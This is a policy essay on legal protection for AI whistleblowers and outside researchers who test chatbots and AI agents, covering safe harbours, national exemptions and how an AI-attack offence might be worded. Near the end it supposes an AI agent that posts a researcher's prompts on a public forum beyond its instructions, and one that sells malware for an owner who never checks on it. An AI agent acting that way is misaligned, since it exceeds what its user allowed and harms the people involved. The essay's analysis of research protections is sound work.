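Sullivan's lawyers say 31 other people at Uber knew of the 2016 breach. If so, any of them could have told the FTC, but for a year nobody did. Employees often have the only information that would expose a hidden incident, and their contracts usually forbid them to share it.

AI companies have sometimes restricted what staff can say beyond ordinary confidentiality. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and dropped the requirement. The following month a group of current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.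 The letter, as quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier AI safety bill, complained that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is inadequate because it covers illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

Trade secret law has the same limit. Since 2016, federal law has protected a person from liability under any trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An OpenAI engineer could use this protection to tell a regulator that the company had failed to file a required incident report. He could not safely rely on it to report a dangerous but lawful experiment, or to tell a journalist about either. The provision does not mention breach of contract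 claims, though courts are generally reluctant to enforce contracts that stop people from reporting crimes to the authorities.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees who report violations of the Act, and those who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Frontier developers may not punish such reports or use contracts to prevent them, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the Act protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or employees in unrelated roles, such as sales, although California's general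 whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, without requiring them to show that anyone had broken the law. Companies could not make workers sign these rights away. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

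Protection from dismissal may still not be enough to get employees to report. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how large American corporate frauds came to light. They found that in 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often lets a whistleblower share in the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. An AI engineer with valuable shares has much more to lose than most of the people in that study, and a right to sue for reinstatement might not persuade her to risk them.

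## Safe harbours and legal defences for researchers

A whistleblower law may protect an employee who reports her own company, but a researcher outside the company has to rely on several protections, each of which binds only some of the people who could take legal action against her.

| Protection | Who gives it | Whom it binds | What it covers | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2022 | Justice Department | Federal prosecutors | CFAA charges over good-faith security research | Before a charge |
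| Belgian and Portuguese exemptions | National law | Prosecutors and courts in that country | Certain computer crimes, if the researcher meets the conditions | Before a charge and at trial |
| Planned British defence | Parliament | Courts | Unauthorised access, possibly only scanning | At trial |
| HackerOne's framework | Each company that adopts it | That company | Tests of its own AI systems | Before a threat or lawsuit |
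| Technical safe harbour | AI company | That company | Closed accounts | Before a ban or soon after |

A legal defence that works only at trial does not stop police from investigating a researcher. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his front door after somebody wrongly connected his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack.

### The Justice Department's promise

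In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges if the evidence shows that a person intended and carried out good-faith security research. It took the definition almost word for word from the copyright exemption for security research. The work must aim solely to find or correct security flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to make the product or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if he calls it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge, which should catch some mistakes.

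The definition covers some kinds of AI testing more clearly than others. If our researcher's bypass makes a chatbot write working malware, she can reasonably call that a security flaw. But if she is testing whether the chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men, there is no attacker, and a prosecutor could say she was not looking for a security flaw.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and every American state has its own computer crime law. In October 2021 the governor of Missouri called for a criminal investigation of Josh Renaud, a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' social security numbers in the source code of a state website. His newspaper had held the story until the state fixed the problem. Four months later, a county prosecutor declined to charge him. The federal policy came out that spring, but it would not have protected him from state charges. It also does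 not stop a company from suing under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

A later administration can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so they could in theory charge a researcher for a test she ran while the policy was in force. She could argue that this was unfair, but the manual containing the policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court.

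Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said when announcing the policy that the department "has never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". If that is right, the policy changed prosecutors' decisions very little, and its main benefit is that researchers now know what those decisions are likely to be.

British researchers sometimes get verbal assurances about prosecution. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later raised concerns about it with a senior police officer, who replied that prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Researchers and industry groups complained that nobody can run a business, buy professional insurance or instruct colleagues on that basis. Insurers could at least review a written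 policy.

### Exemptions in Portugal, Belgium and Germany

Portugal went further in December 2025. Decree-Law 125/2025, which implements the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, amended the country's cybercrime law so that certain acts of unauthorised access and interception are not punishable if the researcher meets a set of conditions. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), the law accepts that some security work happens without explicit permission or goes further than the researcher expected. The conditions are roughly these:

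- She acts only to find vulnerabilities, and she did not create them herself.
- She reports what she finds immediately, to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity centre.
- She does no more than she needs to do to detect the flaw. Denial-of-service attacks, phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware are all out.
- She keeps any data confidential and deletes it within ten days of the fix.
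- She seeks no financial gain beyond her normal professional pay.

A researcher can check most of these conditions before she starts, which is the law's great advantage over a general test of good faith. The ban on gain is harder to check. A salaried tester clearly meets it, but an independent bug hunter who lives on bounties might have to argue that they are her normal pay.

Belgium has had an exemption for security researchers since February 2023 and rewrote it in 2024. Researchers must act without intent to defraud or harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate to establish that the vulnerability exists. They must send the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium a short notice within 24 hours of finding it and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish the vulnerability without the centre's consent, so they cannot press a company by threatening to publish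 and can only hope that the centre will press it instead.

Germany's reform has taken longer. In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft under which access would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a vulnerability and report it to someone who could fix it, and the access was necessary for that. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, and the draft lapsed when the parliament ended. The next coalition promised in its 2025 agreement to give researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse. The draft might have helped the programmer whom a German court fined over the exposed Modern Solution database, since he reported what he found.

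All three approaches cover only vulnerabilities, so they would not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives ordinary users dangerous medical advice. National exemptions also protect researchers only from that country's laws. A researcher in Antwerp who tests a chatbot on a server in Virginia may be safe from prosecution in Belgium but still be subject to American law.

### The British plan

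Since 2020, campaigners have asked for a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* reports that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, turned down two amendments in the House of Lords in January 2025 because he thought criminals could exploit them as a loophole.

Less than a year later the government changed course. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that it was looking at a "statutory defence" that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that in February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, described to MPs "a limited defence" to section 1 of the Act, the offence of unauthorised access. The opposition had proposed that ministers review a defence centred on essential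 services, but Narayan thought a workable defence had to cover the whole economy. More than 75 people from cybersecurity organisations had attended a meeting on the Home Office's proposal. Narayan told the committee that the government had already decided to reform the Act and only had to decide how.

A defence to section 1 would not cover section 3A, on tools, or the offences of encouraging and assisting crime. A researcher could therefore have a defence for finding a flaw but not for giving a colleague the program that demonstrates it.

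In May 2026 ministers put the reform into the planned National Security Bill. In its briefing, the government promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" and proposed Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict people they consider a continuing threat. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that ministers had not yet published a draft or settled how far the reform would go.

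A week later The Record published what people briefed on the plans had told it:

- The defence would apply only to researchers whom prosecutors had charged with scanning systems that face the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability.
- She would have to do the work herself and could not direct others to do it.
- She would have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.

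Officials told the sources that about 300 people hold that accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the industry's nearly 70,000 workers. Even they would gain little. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from abroad. A researcher who must stop at the first sign of a flaw cannot confirm that it is real or how serious it is, and companies routinely ask for proof before they act. The rule against directing others would prohibit the usual arrangement in which a senior tester supervises juniors or automated tools.

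Accreditation drew the most criticism of these conditions. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for talking to researchers but warned that rules tied to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Several sources suspected that the government mainly wanted to reduce its own legal risk, because officials had acknowledged in meetings that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre replied that its work complies with the law. The Home Office said the Bill would balance legitimate research against national security. It also said it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may well be broader.

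The reported plan would not help our researcher, because typing prompts into a chatbot is not scanning. The proposals also did not address AI agents, so it is unclear whether an accredited tester who sets an agent to scan overnight would count as conducting the test personally.

The CyberUp Campaign, which leads the lobbying for reform, wants a defence based on four principles, according to Computer Weekly. The benefits of the work must outweigh the potential harm. The researcher must also take all reasonable steps to minimise the risks, act honestly and with the clear aim of improving security, and be competent, as shown by qualifications and professional memberships.

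These principles would cover far more work than the government's reported plan, including careful testing of a chatbot. But a court would judge the first two only after the work was done, and a cautious university lawyer will underestimate what it would allow. The fourth principle shares some of the weakness of accreditation, since a self-taught bug hunter may have a long record of good reports but no professional memberships. The campaign could fix this by letting past reports count as evidence of competence.

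These designs would have treated Daniel Cuthbert differently. A London court convicted Cuthbert, a consultant, in 2005 after he altered a charity website's address to check whether the site was fake. He found no flaw to report, so an exemption built around reporting, like Portugal's, fits his case poorly. He had no accreditation of the kind now proposed, and editing one address by hand is probably not scanning. He would have had a good case under CyberUp's principles because he did no damage and worked in security, but he would have had to persuade the court that he was protecting more than his own donation.

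In July 2026 the government still expected to use the National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. On 3 December it still described the Bill as forthcoming. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) listed measures that ministers will pursue through the Bill, including a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, but did not mention researchers. A year after Jarvis's announcement, the legal position of British researchers has not changed.

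### What a company can promise

A company, unlike a prosecutor, can give a researcher permission to test its computers. If it does so in advance, the access is authorised, and the CFAA and section 1 largely cease to apply. A published promise can give the same permission to everyone who follows its rules.

A company that adopts HackerOne's January 2026 framework for AI research agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to waive the terms of service that would forbid it. The company also agrees to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. A letter from the system's owner confirming that it approved the test may end such a dispute quickly, but the company's support does not bind the third party.

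AI products often involve third parties. A retailer's shopping assistant may run on another company's model, which sits in a third company's data centre. The retailer can waive its own terms but not the model developer's, and the developer may close the account the assistant depends on. An agent that logs into an outside shop also involves that shop's owner. No company can authorise what the criminal law forbids outright, which is why Britain plans separate ministerial authorisation for testing models for child abuse images.

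Permission from someone without the authority to give it can be worse than none, because the tester relies on it. In September 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its security, including that of its buildings. A county sheriff arrested two of the firm's employees inside a courthouse at night, although they carried a letter of authorisation. The county maintained that the state had no authority to permit a test of the building. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than four months later.

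In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure rules. Longpre and colleagues did not want the developer alone to judge good faith, since it has an interest in the outcome. Under the technical one, the developer would also promise not to close researchers' accounts for such work. It could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or it could offer an independent appeal and give reasons for each ban.

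An appeal is a weaker remedy than advance approval, but it is open to everybody. Advance approval protects researchers from the first day, but those without an institution need to find a sponsor. Registration also lets the company identify a tester's account. A company that wanted to look good could treat that account differently, and the researcher might not notice. Developers can also fairly object that a registered account with weaker monitoring is a valuable target for criminals.

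Auditors get the most protection but the least freedom. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The auditors would have to be expert, independent of the developer, and able to protect its secrets.

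The law on unauthorised access hardly matters to an auditor invited by the developer, because a contract sets out what she may do. The same contract can stop her from publishing. She can see training records and internal incidents that outsiders cannot, but she is unlikely to be the one who discovers a flaw by casually trying an unusual prompt. Audits therefore supplement legal protection for outside researchers but are a poor substitute for it.

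### The researcher's choice under each protection

In the invented example from the discussion of deterrence, the researcher dropped a test worth 5,000 to her because she faced a 10% chance of a legal threat costing 30,000 and a 0.2% chance of a prosecution costing 2 million.

Suppose that a prosecutors' promise or a statutory exemption cuts her chance of prosecution to 0.02%. Some risk remains because a state prosecutor may ignore the promise and a court may find that she broke a condition. The exemption in the table follows the Belgian model, which requires her to ask before publishing, and this lowers the value of the test to 4,000. A defence at trial does not change her chance of being charged, but it cuts the cost of a charge to 500,000 because she will probably win after an expensive and frightening year. The reported British plan, if it covers her test at all, lowers the test's value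 to 1,000 because she cannot confirm the flaw. A company's promise cuts the chance of a threat to 1%. It also makes her access lawful, which cuts the chance of prosecution to 0.02%.

| Protection | Value of the test | Expected cost of threats | Expected cost of prosecution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Drops the test |
| Prosecutors' promise | 5,000 | 3,000 | 400 | Goes ahead, 1,600 better off |
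| Exemption, consent needed to publish | 4,000 | 3,000 | 400 | Goes ahead, 600 better off |
| Defence at trial | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Goes ahead, 1,000 better off |
| Reported British plan, accredited tester | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Drops the test |
| Company's promise | 5,000 | 300 | 400 | Goes ahead, 4,300 better off |
| Company's promise, but the test reaches another company's system | 5,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 | Drops the test |

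The order of the middle rows depends on the guesses, and a researcher who hates uncertainty may prefer an exemption to a promise that the next administration can withdraw. The gap between the company's promise and the state's options depends less on the guesses, because none of the state's options here reduces the 3,000 she expects to lose to threats.

Account bans widen the gap. A 20% chance of losing an account worth 10,000 to her other work raises her expected costs by 2,000. The three state protections that had persuaded her to go ahead are then no longer enough. The company's promise not to sue still leaves her 2,300 better off, and a technical safe harbour would restore most of the rest.

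### Attackers who pose as researchers

In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have protected anyone whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. Lord Fuller, a Conservative who runs IT security at his own business, called it a "hackers' charter" that would give a malevolent intruder "a ready defence", according to Parallel Parliament. He feared that criminals would use AI to attack on an industrial scale and then plead the public interest. Baroness Coffey, another Conservative, accepted the part about crime but thought the public interest defence too elastic. The amendment did not become law.

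Industry argues that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals as a result, according to The Record. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The American policy is an instruction to prosecutors, so defendants cannot rely on it in court. Germany still had no exemption in force in spring 2025. A 2016 French law mainly lets the state's cybersecurity agency keep a good-faith reporter's name from prosecutors. Belgium's exemption is the closest to what British campaigners want, but it is less than four years old. Industry also has an interest in the conclusion, and the lack of reported difficulty does not establish how many prosecutions failed.

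Individual cases suggest that courts can distinguish good-faith research from other intrusions, at least when there is evidence of what the defendant did. In 2013 a Dutch court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for entering a medical laboratory's system with a password he had obtained from a patient. The court accepted that exposing poor security could serve the public, but found that he had viewed and printed more files than he needed to show the problem. The two men who took Uber's data in 2016 pleaded guilty in 2019, even though they had a signed agreement that described their break-in as research.

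Conditions about conduct are harder to fake than conditions about motive. Anyone can claim to have meant well, but an attacker who wants to use Portugal's exemption has to report the flaw at once, take almost no data and delete it afterwards, as an honest researcher would. The exemption is easier to abuse if the police catch an attacker before he has had time to report or steal anything. Legislators can reduce this abuse by making the defendant prove the defence, but that increases the risk for honest testers who keep poor notes.

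In the worked example, an attacker faced a 1% chance of a prosecution costing him 2 million, or 20,000 on average. If one attacker in ten could escape by posing as a researcher, the average would fall to 18,000. An attacker who expected to gain 100,000 would attack either way, and the law would stop deterring only those who expected to gain between 18,000 and 20,000. If half could escape, the average would fall to 10,000 and the objection would be serious. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well courts can tell true claims from false ones, which probably differs between a vague public-interest test and a list like Portugal's.

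Lord Fuller also objected that the amendment would protect a person who found something but leave a person who found nothing guilty. The amendment's wording does not clearly require that, but any protection that depends on reporting a flaw raises this problem. The German draft avoided it by basing protection on what the person intended to find and whom they intended to tell.

His point about automation is the hardest to answer. A duty to report restrains someone who probes ten systems more than it restrains someone whose AI agent probes ten thousand and also writes the reports. The British idea that the tester must act personally would address this, but it would also exclude tools that honest testers increasingly use. Limiting what the agent may do to each system, and holding the person who launched it responsible for every breach, would exclude less honest testing.

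### Whether protection has changed behaviour

The best figures on safe harbours come from the US Defense Department, which in November 2016 published rules for reporting flaws in its public websites and promised not to pursue people who followed them. Before that, outsiders had no clear lawful way to report flaws. By March 2024 the department had processed 50,000 reports, so many people were evidently willing to test military websites once they had permission. But the department introduced the reporting address and the protection at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more, and some of those people may have been testing quietly before.

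There is much less evidence about changes in the law. According to TheyWorkForYou, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer told the committee that countries with more favourable rules, such as the United States and Israel, are more resilient, citing the law professor John Child. Both countries also have large security industries and spend heavily on defence, so the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of the rules. The Record reports industry's claim that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. If so, the law is moving research abroad as well as preventing it, and some of the research Britain gained from a reform would be work returning from abroad, which would not add to the total.

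In 2020, the CyberUp campaign found that 80% of security professionals were concerned about prosecution for doing their jobs. It also estimates that a legal defence could increase the British security industry's revenue, now £11.9 billion, by up to 20%, or about £2.4 billion. The campaign's forecast is hard to reconcile with the two surveys of researchers, in which threats from companies were far more common than court cases.

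Portugal could provide better evidence, because its exemption has a clear starting date and the national cybersecurity centre receives the reports. But immunity now requires reporting to the centre, so researchers who used to write only to the company will write to both, and the number of reports will rise even if nobody runs more tests. A study could avoid this problem by counting the flaws that companies fix after an outsider's report, and by comparing Portuguese companies with similar ones in Spain.

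## How the wording of an offence can spare legitimate work

Safe harbours and defences help a researcher whose work an offence already covers. Legislators can also word the offence so that it doesn't cover her, though each narrowing lets some wrongdoers through as well. A short example makes the trade-offs easier to follow. This clause is invented:

> (1) A person commits an offence by assisting an AI-enabled attack, or by distributing information or a tool useful for one, while knowing or suspecting that somebody may carry out an attack.
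>
> (2) An AI-enabled attack is any access to a computer, or interference with one, that an AI model conducts or assists.
>
> (3) Anyone who loses money because of the offence may sue the offender.

A legislator might well propose this offence after a bad incident. Its merits are that it is short, it covers a seller who avoids asking what his customers want, and police can use it before anybody is hurt. But under subsection (2), a man whose AI assistant opens his email counts as having carried out an attack, and the friend who recommended the assistant counts as having helped him. No prosecutor would charge either of them, but a university lawyer reviewing a research proposal has to take the wording seriously.

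### What the helper intends or knows

Almost anyone who publishes security work suspects that a criminal may read it, so replacing "knowing or suspecting" with "intending" protects more honest people than any other single change. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025), which would add AI crimes to the state's penal code, would impose four years in prison on anyone who "designs, distributes, catalogues, or warehouses" AI systems for other people, but only if the person intends them to commit crimes. The host of a public repository catalogues and stores such systems, so only the intent requirement would keep the host from committing a felony.

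The change leaves out the seller who doesn't care what his customers do. Prosecutors can sometimes infer intent from his advertising or the help he gives buyers, but a careful seller leaves little such evidence. The redraft therefore also covers someone who knows that a particular recipient plans an attack. The knowledge has to concern a particular recipient because a host with 10,000 readers can be sure that some of them are criminals. The supplier need not know the victim or the date, since otherwise suppliers could escape liability by telling customers to keep those details to themselves.

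Legislators can also set the intent requirement too high. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material. A seller whose program also draws landscapes can argue that abuse images were not his only aim.

An intent requirement does little to protect a researcher whose planned act is itself a crime. Only rules about permission or research can protect her. Michigan's bill would also impose eight years, on top of any other sentence, for possessing an AI system with intent to use it to commit another crime. If a researcher sends an AI agent into a stranger's server without permission, and that access is criminal, she intends to commit that crime even though she plans to report the flaw.

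The redraft does not require an attack to take place. Such a requirement would protect people whose help led to nothing, but police would have to wait until someone was attacked, and the intent requirement already protects most of those who acted in good faith.

### What counts as a tool for crime

An offence that covers anything useful for an attack could cover a laptop or a textbook on networks. Legislators tend to define AI just as broadly. Michigan's criminal bill applies to "any machine-based system that can process data", with exclusions for things such as search engines, so it might cover a spreadsheet.

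Sellers who deal in bulk with anonymous buyers are still a problem, because they know that most of the buyers are criminals but not which ones. The redraft adds a separate offence of selling a tool designed mainly for attacks while knowing that buyers use it for attacks. This offence does not cover makers of password crackers and network scanners, because their products have ordinary uses.

A tool's design would not be enough by itself. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has no lawful purpose, but antivirus companies need samples of it to build their defences. According to testimony before the Maryland General Assembly, Michigan dealt with this in 2018 by banning possession only when the holder intends to use the ransomware. The redraft protects a firm that supplies samples to antivirus laboratories because the offence requires knowledge of what buyers do.

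A seller can get around this offence by adding a practice mode and calling his product a training kit. A court can look at what the program does and how he advertised it, but some sellers will still be acquitted. The offence also doesn't cover people who give malware away to build a reputation, unless prosecutors can prove that those people intended an attack.

### Permission inside the definition

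American states have tried three ways of defining an AI cyberattack. The definitions appear in measures that regulate AI developers and cover only very large disasters, but legislators drafting a criminal clause would also need a definition and are likely to borrow one of these.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), a companion to the criminal bill, covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention permission. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Neither defines "cyberattack". The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses California's phrase and defines a cyberattack as requiring both access without authorisation, or beyond it, and damage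 to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

| Activity, ignoring the size of the harm | Michigan bill | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hired tester directs an AI model step by step | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A hired tester leaves an AI agent scanning overnight | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| A criminal directs an AI model step by step | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
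| An unsupervised agent copies records without permission and damages nothing | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not a cyberattack, but possibly theft |

A court in Michigan or California might help a hired tester by deciding that an attack with the owner's consent is not an attack. He doesn't need that argument in Connecticut, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends Connecticut's definition to other legislators for this reason. It also notes that a definition is not a safe harbour, because a developer may still treat an authorised test as misuse.

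Connecticut's experience will provide little evidence on whether better wording reduces refusals by AI models. According to Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*, the Act's rules for frontier developers only protect whistleblowers, so developers don't have to build a safety framework around the definition. The maximum penalty under those rules is $1,000 per violation.

Connecticut's wording also has two gaps that a criminal clause should avoid. It does not cover someone who copies personal data and leaves the originals intact, as Uber's hackers did in 2016, because copying does not impair the data's integrity or availability. It also does not cover a criminal who closely supervises his AI model. The redraft keeps Michigan's idea of AI assistance and Connecticut's authorisation requirement, but drops the requirements that the attack cause damage and lack oversight. It defines an attack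 as entering or interfering with a computer, with an AI model's help, without permission from somebody entitled to give it.

That still leaves open whether breaking a website's terms of service ends the permission to use it. A 2018 Georgia bill, which the governor vetoed, excluded breaches of terms from a new access offence. The security company Rapid7 (2018) welcomed that exclusion as an improvement on federal law. The redraft includes it too, so the offence would not cover people who abuse a service without getting past any barrier. The service's owner could still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

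### Publication and reports

If an offence requires intent or specific knowledge, most people who publish research or report incidents are safe without an exception. An exception still helps because intent has to be inferred, and police may suspect it long before a court finds there was none. A researcher can check in advance whether she meets a condition such as having reported a flaw to its owner.

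The narrowest exceptions cover only private reports. The British opposition's February 2026 proposal, reproduced on TheyWorkForYou, counted research as ethical only if the researcher kept the findings secure and shared them with no one but those responsible for the system. Criminals gain nothing from such a rule, but it also stops a researcher from warning the public if the company ignores her report.

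Rapid7's *Proposed security researcher protection for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* (2021), a draft defence to civil suits, would let a researcher publish a flaw after a delay. She must first take reasonable steps to tell the owner or the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and then wait a reasonable time, which depends on how severe the flaw is, how hard it is to fix and whether the owner is willing to fix it. An uncooperative company can't silence her indefinitely, but she can't know exactly when the wait ends. The redraft adopts this approach and withholds the exception from anyone who wants readers to carry out attacks.

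An exception for information that is already public is simpler. California excludes risks from a model's output if the same information is available elsewhere, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this exclusion among changes that answered opponents' concerns. In a criminal clause, such an exception would not cover new discoveries, and the exemption in China's draft export controls may not either. An exception in a criminal clause would also protect someone who gathers scattered methods into a convenient manual for criminals.

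An exception protects only against the part of the law it applies to. Sophos' *Let's make ransomware more illegal, says Maryland* describes a bill whose exemption for ransomware research covered only one paragraph. The exemption did not extend to the bill's bans on unauthorised access, so a researcher who reported a vulnerability might still have been liable. A supporter told the Maryland General Assembly that the bill would punish people who possessed ransomware for anything other than lawful research. That is accurate for the one paragraph but would not reassure someone who read the rest. The redraft begins its exceptions with "Nothing in this clause applies", so they cover the whole clause.

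Georgia's bill had the opposite fault. It exempted "active defense", which Rapid7 feared would let companies hack back at suspected attackers. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so a counterattack might hit a hospital whose server a criminal had taken over.

Companies also need protection when they report on themselves. Texas does not hold a company liable under its AI law if the company discovers a violation through red-team testing, which removes one reason not to look for violations. But read literally, the provision would also protect a company that discovers a violation and lets it continue. The redraft protects reporting an incident but keeps the company responsible for the incident itself.

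### Who has to prove the exception

Legislators can define an offence so that prosecutors must prove in every case that no exception applies. This gives a researcher the most protection, because a prosecutor without that evidence should not charge her. It also helps an attacker who has wiped his computer, since he may be the only person who knows what he was doing. Rapid7's draft instead creates an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to establish.

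The redraft takes the same middle course as British terrorism law, under which prosecutors must disprove an excuse once the defendant has produced some evidence of it. An honest tester can usually produce an email to the owner, while an attacker who has told nobody has to invent evidence. A clever attacker might write such an email in advance and send it only when the police arrive, but the date it was sent and his earlier behaviour would count against him. Prosecutors must, however, prove lack of permission from the start, because the owner can easily testify that he gave none.

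### Conduct or professional status

The exceptions so far cover talking about a flaw, but not testing a system uninvited or helping a colleague do so. An exception for testing can depend on who the tester is or what she does. Michigan's criminal bill exempts only police officers on duty, so a penetration tester hired by a hospital would have to rely on the intent requirement. The reported British plan would protect a few hundred accredited professionals. Georgia's exception for "legitimate business activity" was broader, but a student testing an app in her spare time would have trouble using it.

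Professional status is easy to check, and a criminal can't acquire it by inventing an explanation after his arrest. But a professional who abuses her position can use her status as a defence unless the exception also limits what she may do, and then those limits provide most of the public's protection.

Under Rapid7's draft, protection depends entirely on the researcher's conduct. She must design the work to avoid unnecessary harm, take only the data she needs, and make no commercial use of the flaw before reporting it. A researcher who finds nothing is also protected, which answers Lord Fuller's complaint about the British amendment.

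Protections for legitimate research can fail if they carry too many conditions. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, describes a 2018 proposal that would require researchers to report within two days, classify the vulnerability under a prescribed scheme and go through a dispute process if the vendor disagreed. She expects researchers to give up on rules like that. With looser conditions, some attackers will claim to be researchers, but she argues that the best system probably tolerates a little abuse.

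She also doubts that such claims often succeed. In 2022 lawyers for Paige Thompson, who had downloaded the data of more than 100 million customers of the bank Capital One, compared her to an ethical hacker. Thompson had also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the bank's servers. The jury convicted her, though hers was an easy case to decide.

The redraft protects a test whose only aim is to find flaws, provided that the tester takes no more data than she needs and promptly reports what she finds. It does not catch a criminal who probes systems within these limits and saves his notes for later. He becomes liable once he uses or sells what he learned.

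### Private lawsuits

Texas lets only its attorney general enforce its AI law, who must first give the offender 60 days to fix the violation. If the invented clause were enforced the same way, companies could not use it to threaten researchers. But prosecutors are busy, and victims of ordinary attacks would lose their best chance of compensation because they could not sue.

Pfefferkorn proposes a narrower change to the CFAA, which would count the cost of fixing a flaw towards the $5,000 loss a company needs in order to sue only if the company needed the fix to stop that particular offender. She points out that a company pays for the repair itself when its own staff find a flaw, and she would treat a flaw reported by an outsider the same way. A court could also order a company whose losses fell short of $5,000 to pay the researcher's legal fees, which would make empty threats to sue riskier.

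Wrongdoers would try to use this rule too. The spyware company NSO Group used a defect in WhatsApp to break into people's phones, then argued that WhatsApp had merely repaired its own defect. The court rejected the argument, and WhatsApp later won the case. NSO would also have lost under Pfefferkorn's wording, because WhatsApp needed the repair to keep NSO out.

No wording in this clause can prevent a suit under contract law. After hiQ won its CFAA appeal against LinkedIn, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

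### Acts of an AI agent

Criminal laws apply to persons, so when a clause doesn't mention AI agents, courts must decide who acted. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, Judge Smith (2026) read "whoever" in the CFAA to mean a person, according to Ropes & Gray. The agent was therefore only the user's tool, but the court left open how it would treat more autonomous agents or a product whose own servers contact the website.

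Under the redraft, a person is responsible for what an agent does on her instructions or with her permission, wherever the software runs. If our researcher tells an agent to send her report to the chatbot's maker and it also posts her prompts on a public forum, she is not responsible for the post, provided she takes it down when she finds out. The rule does not cover someone who tells an agent to make money, never checks on it and profits when it sells malware. A duty to set limits on agents would make him liable, but it would also make carelessness a crime, which the rest of the redraft avoids.

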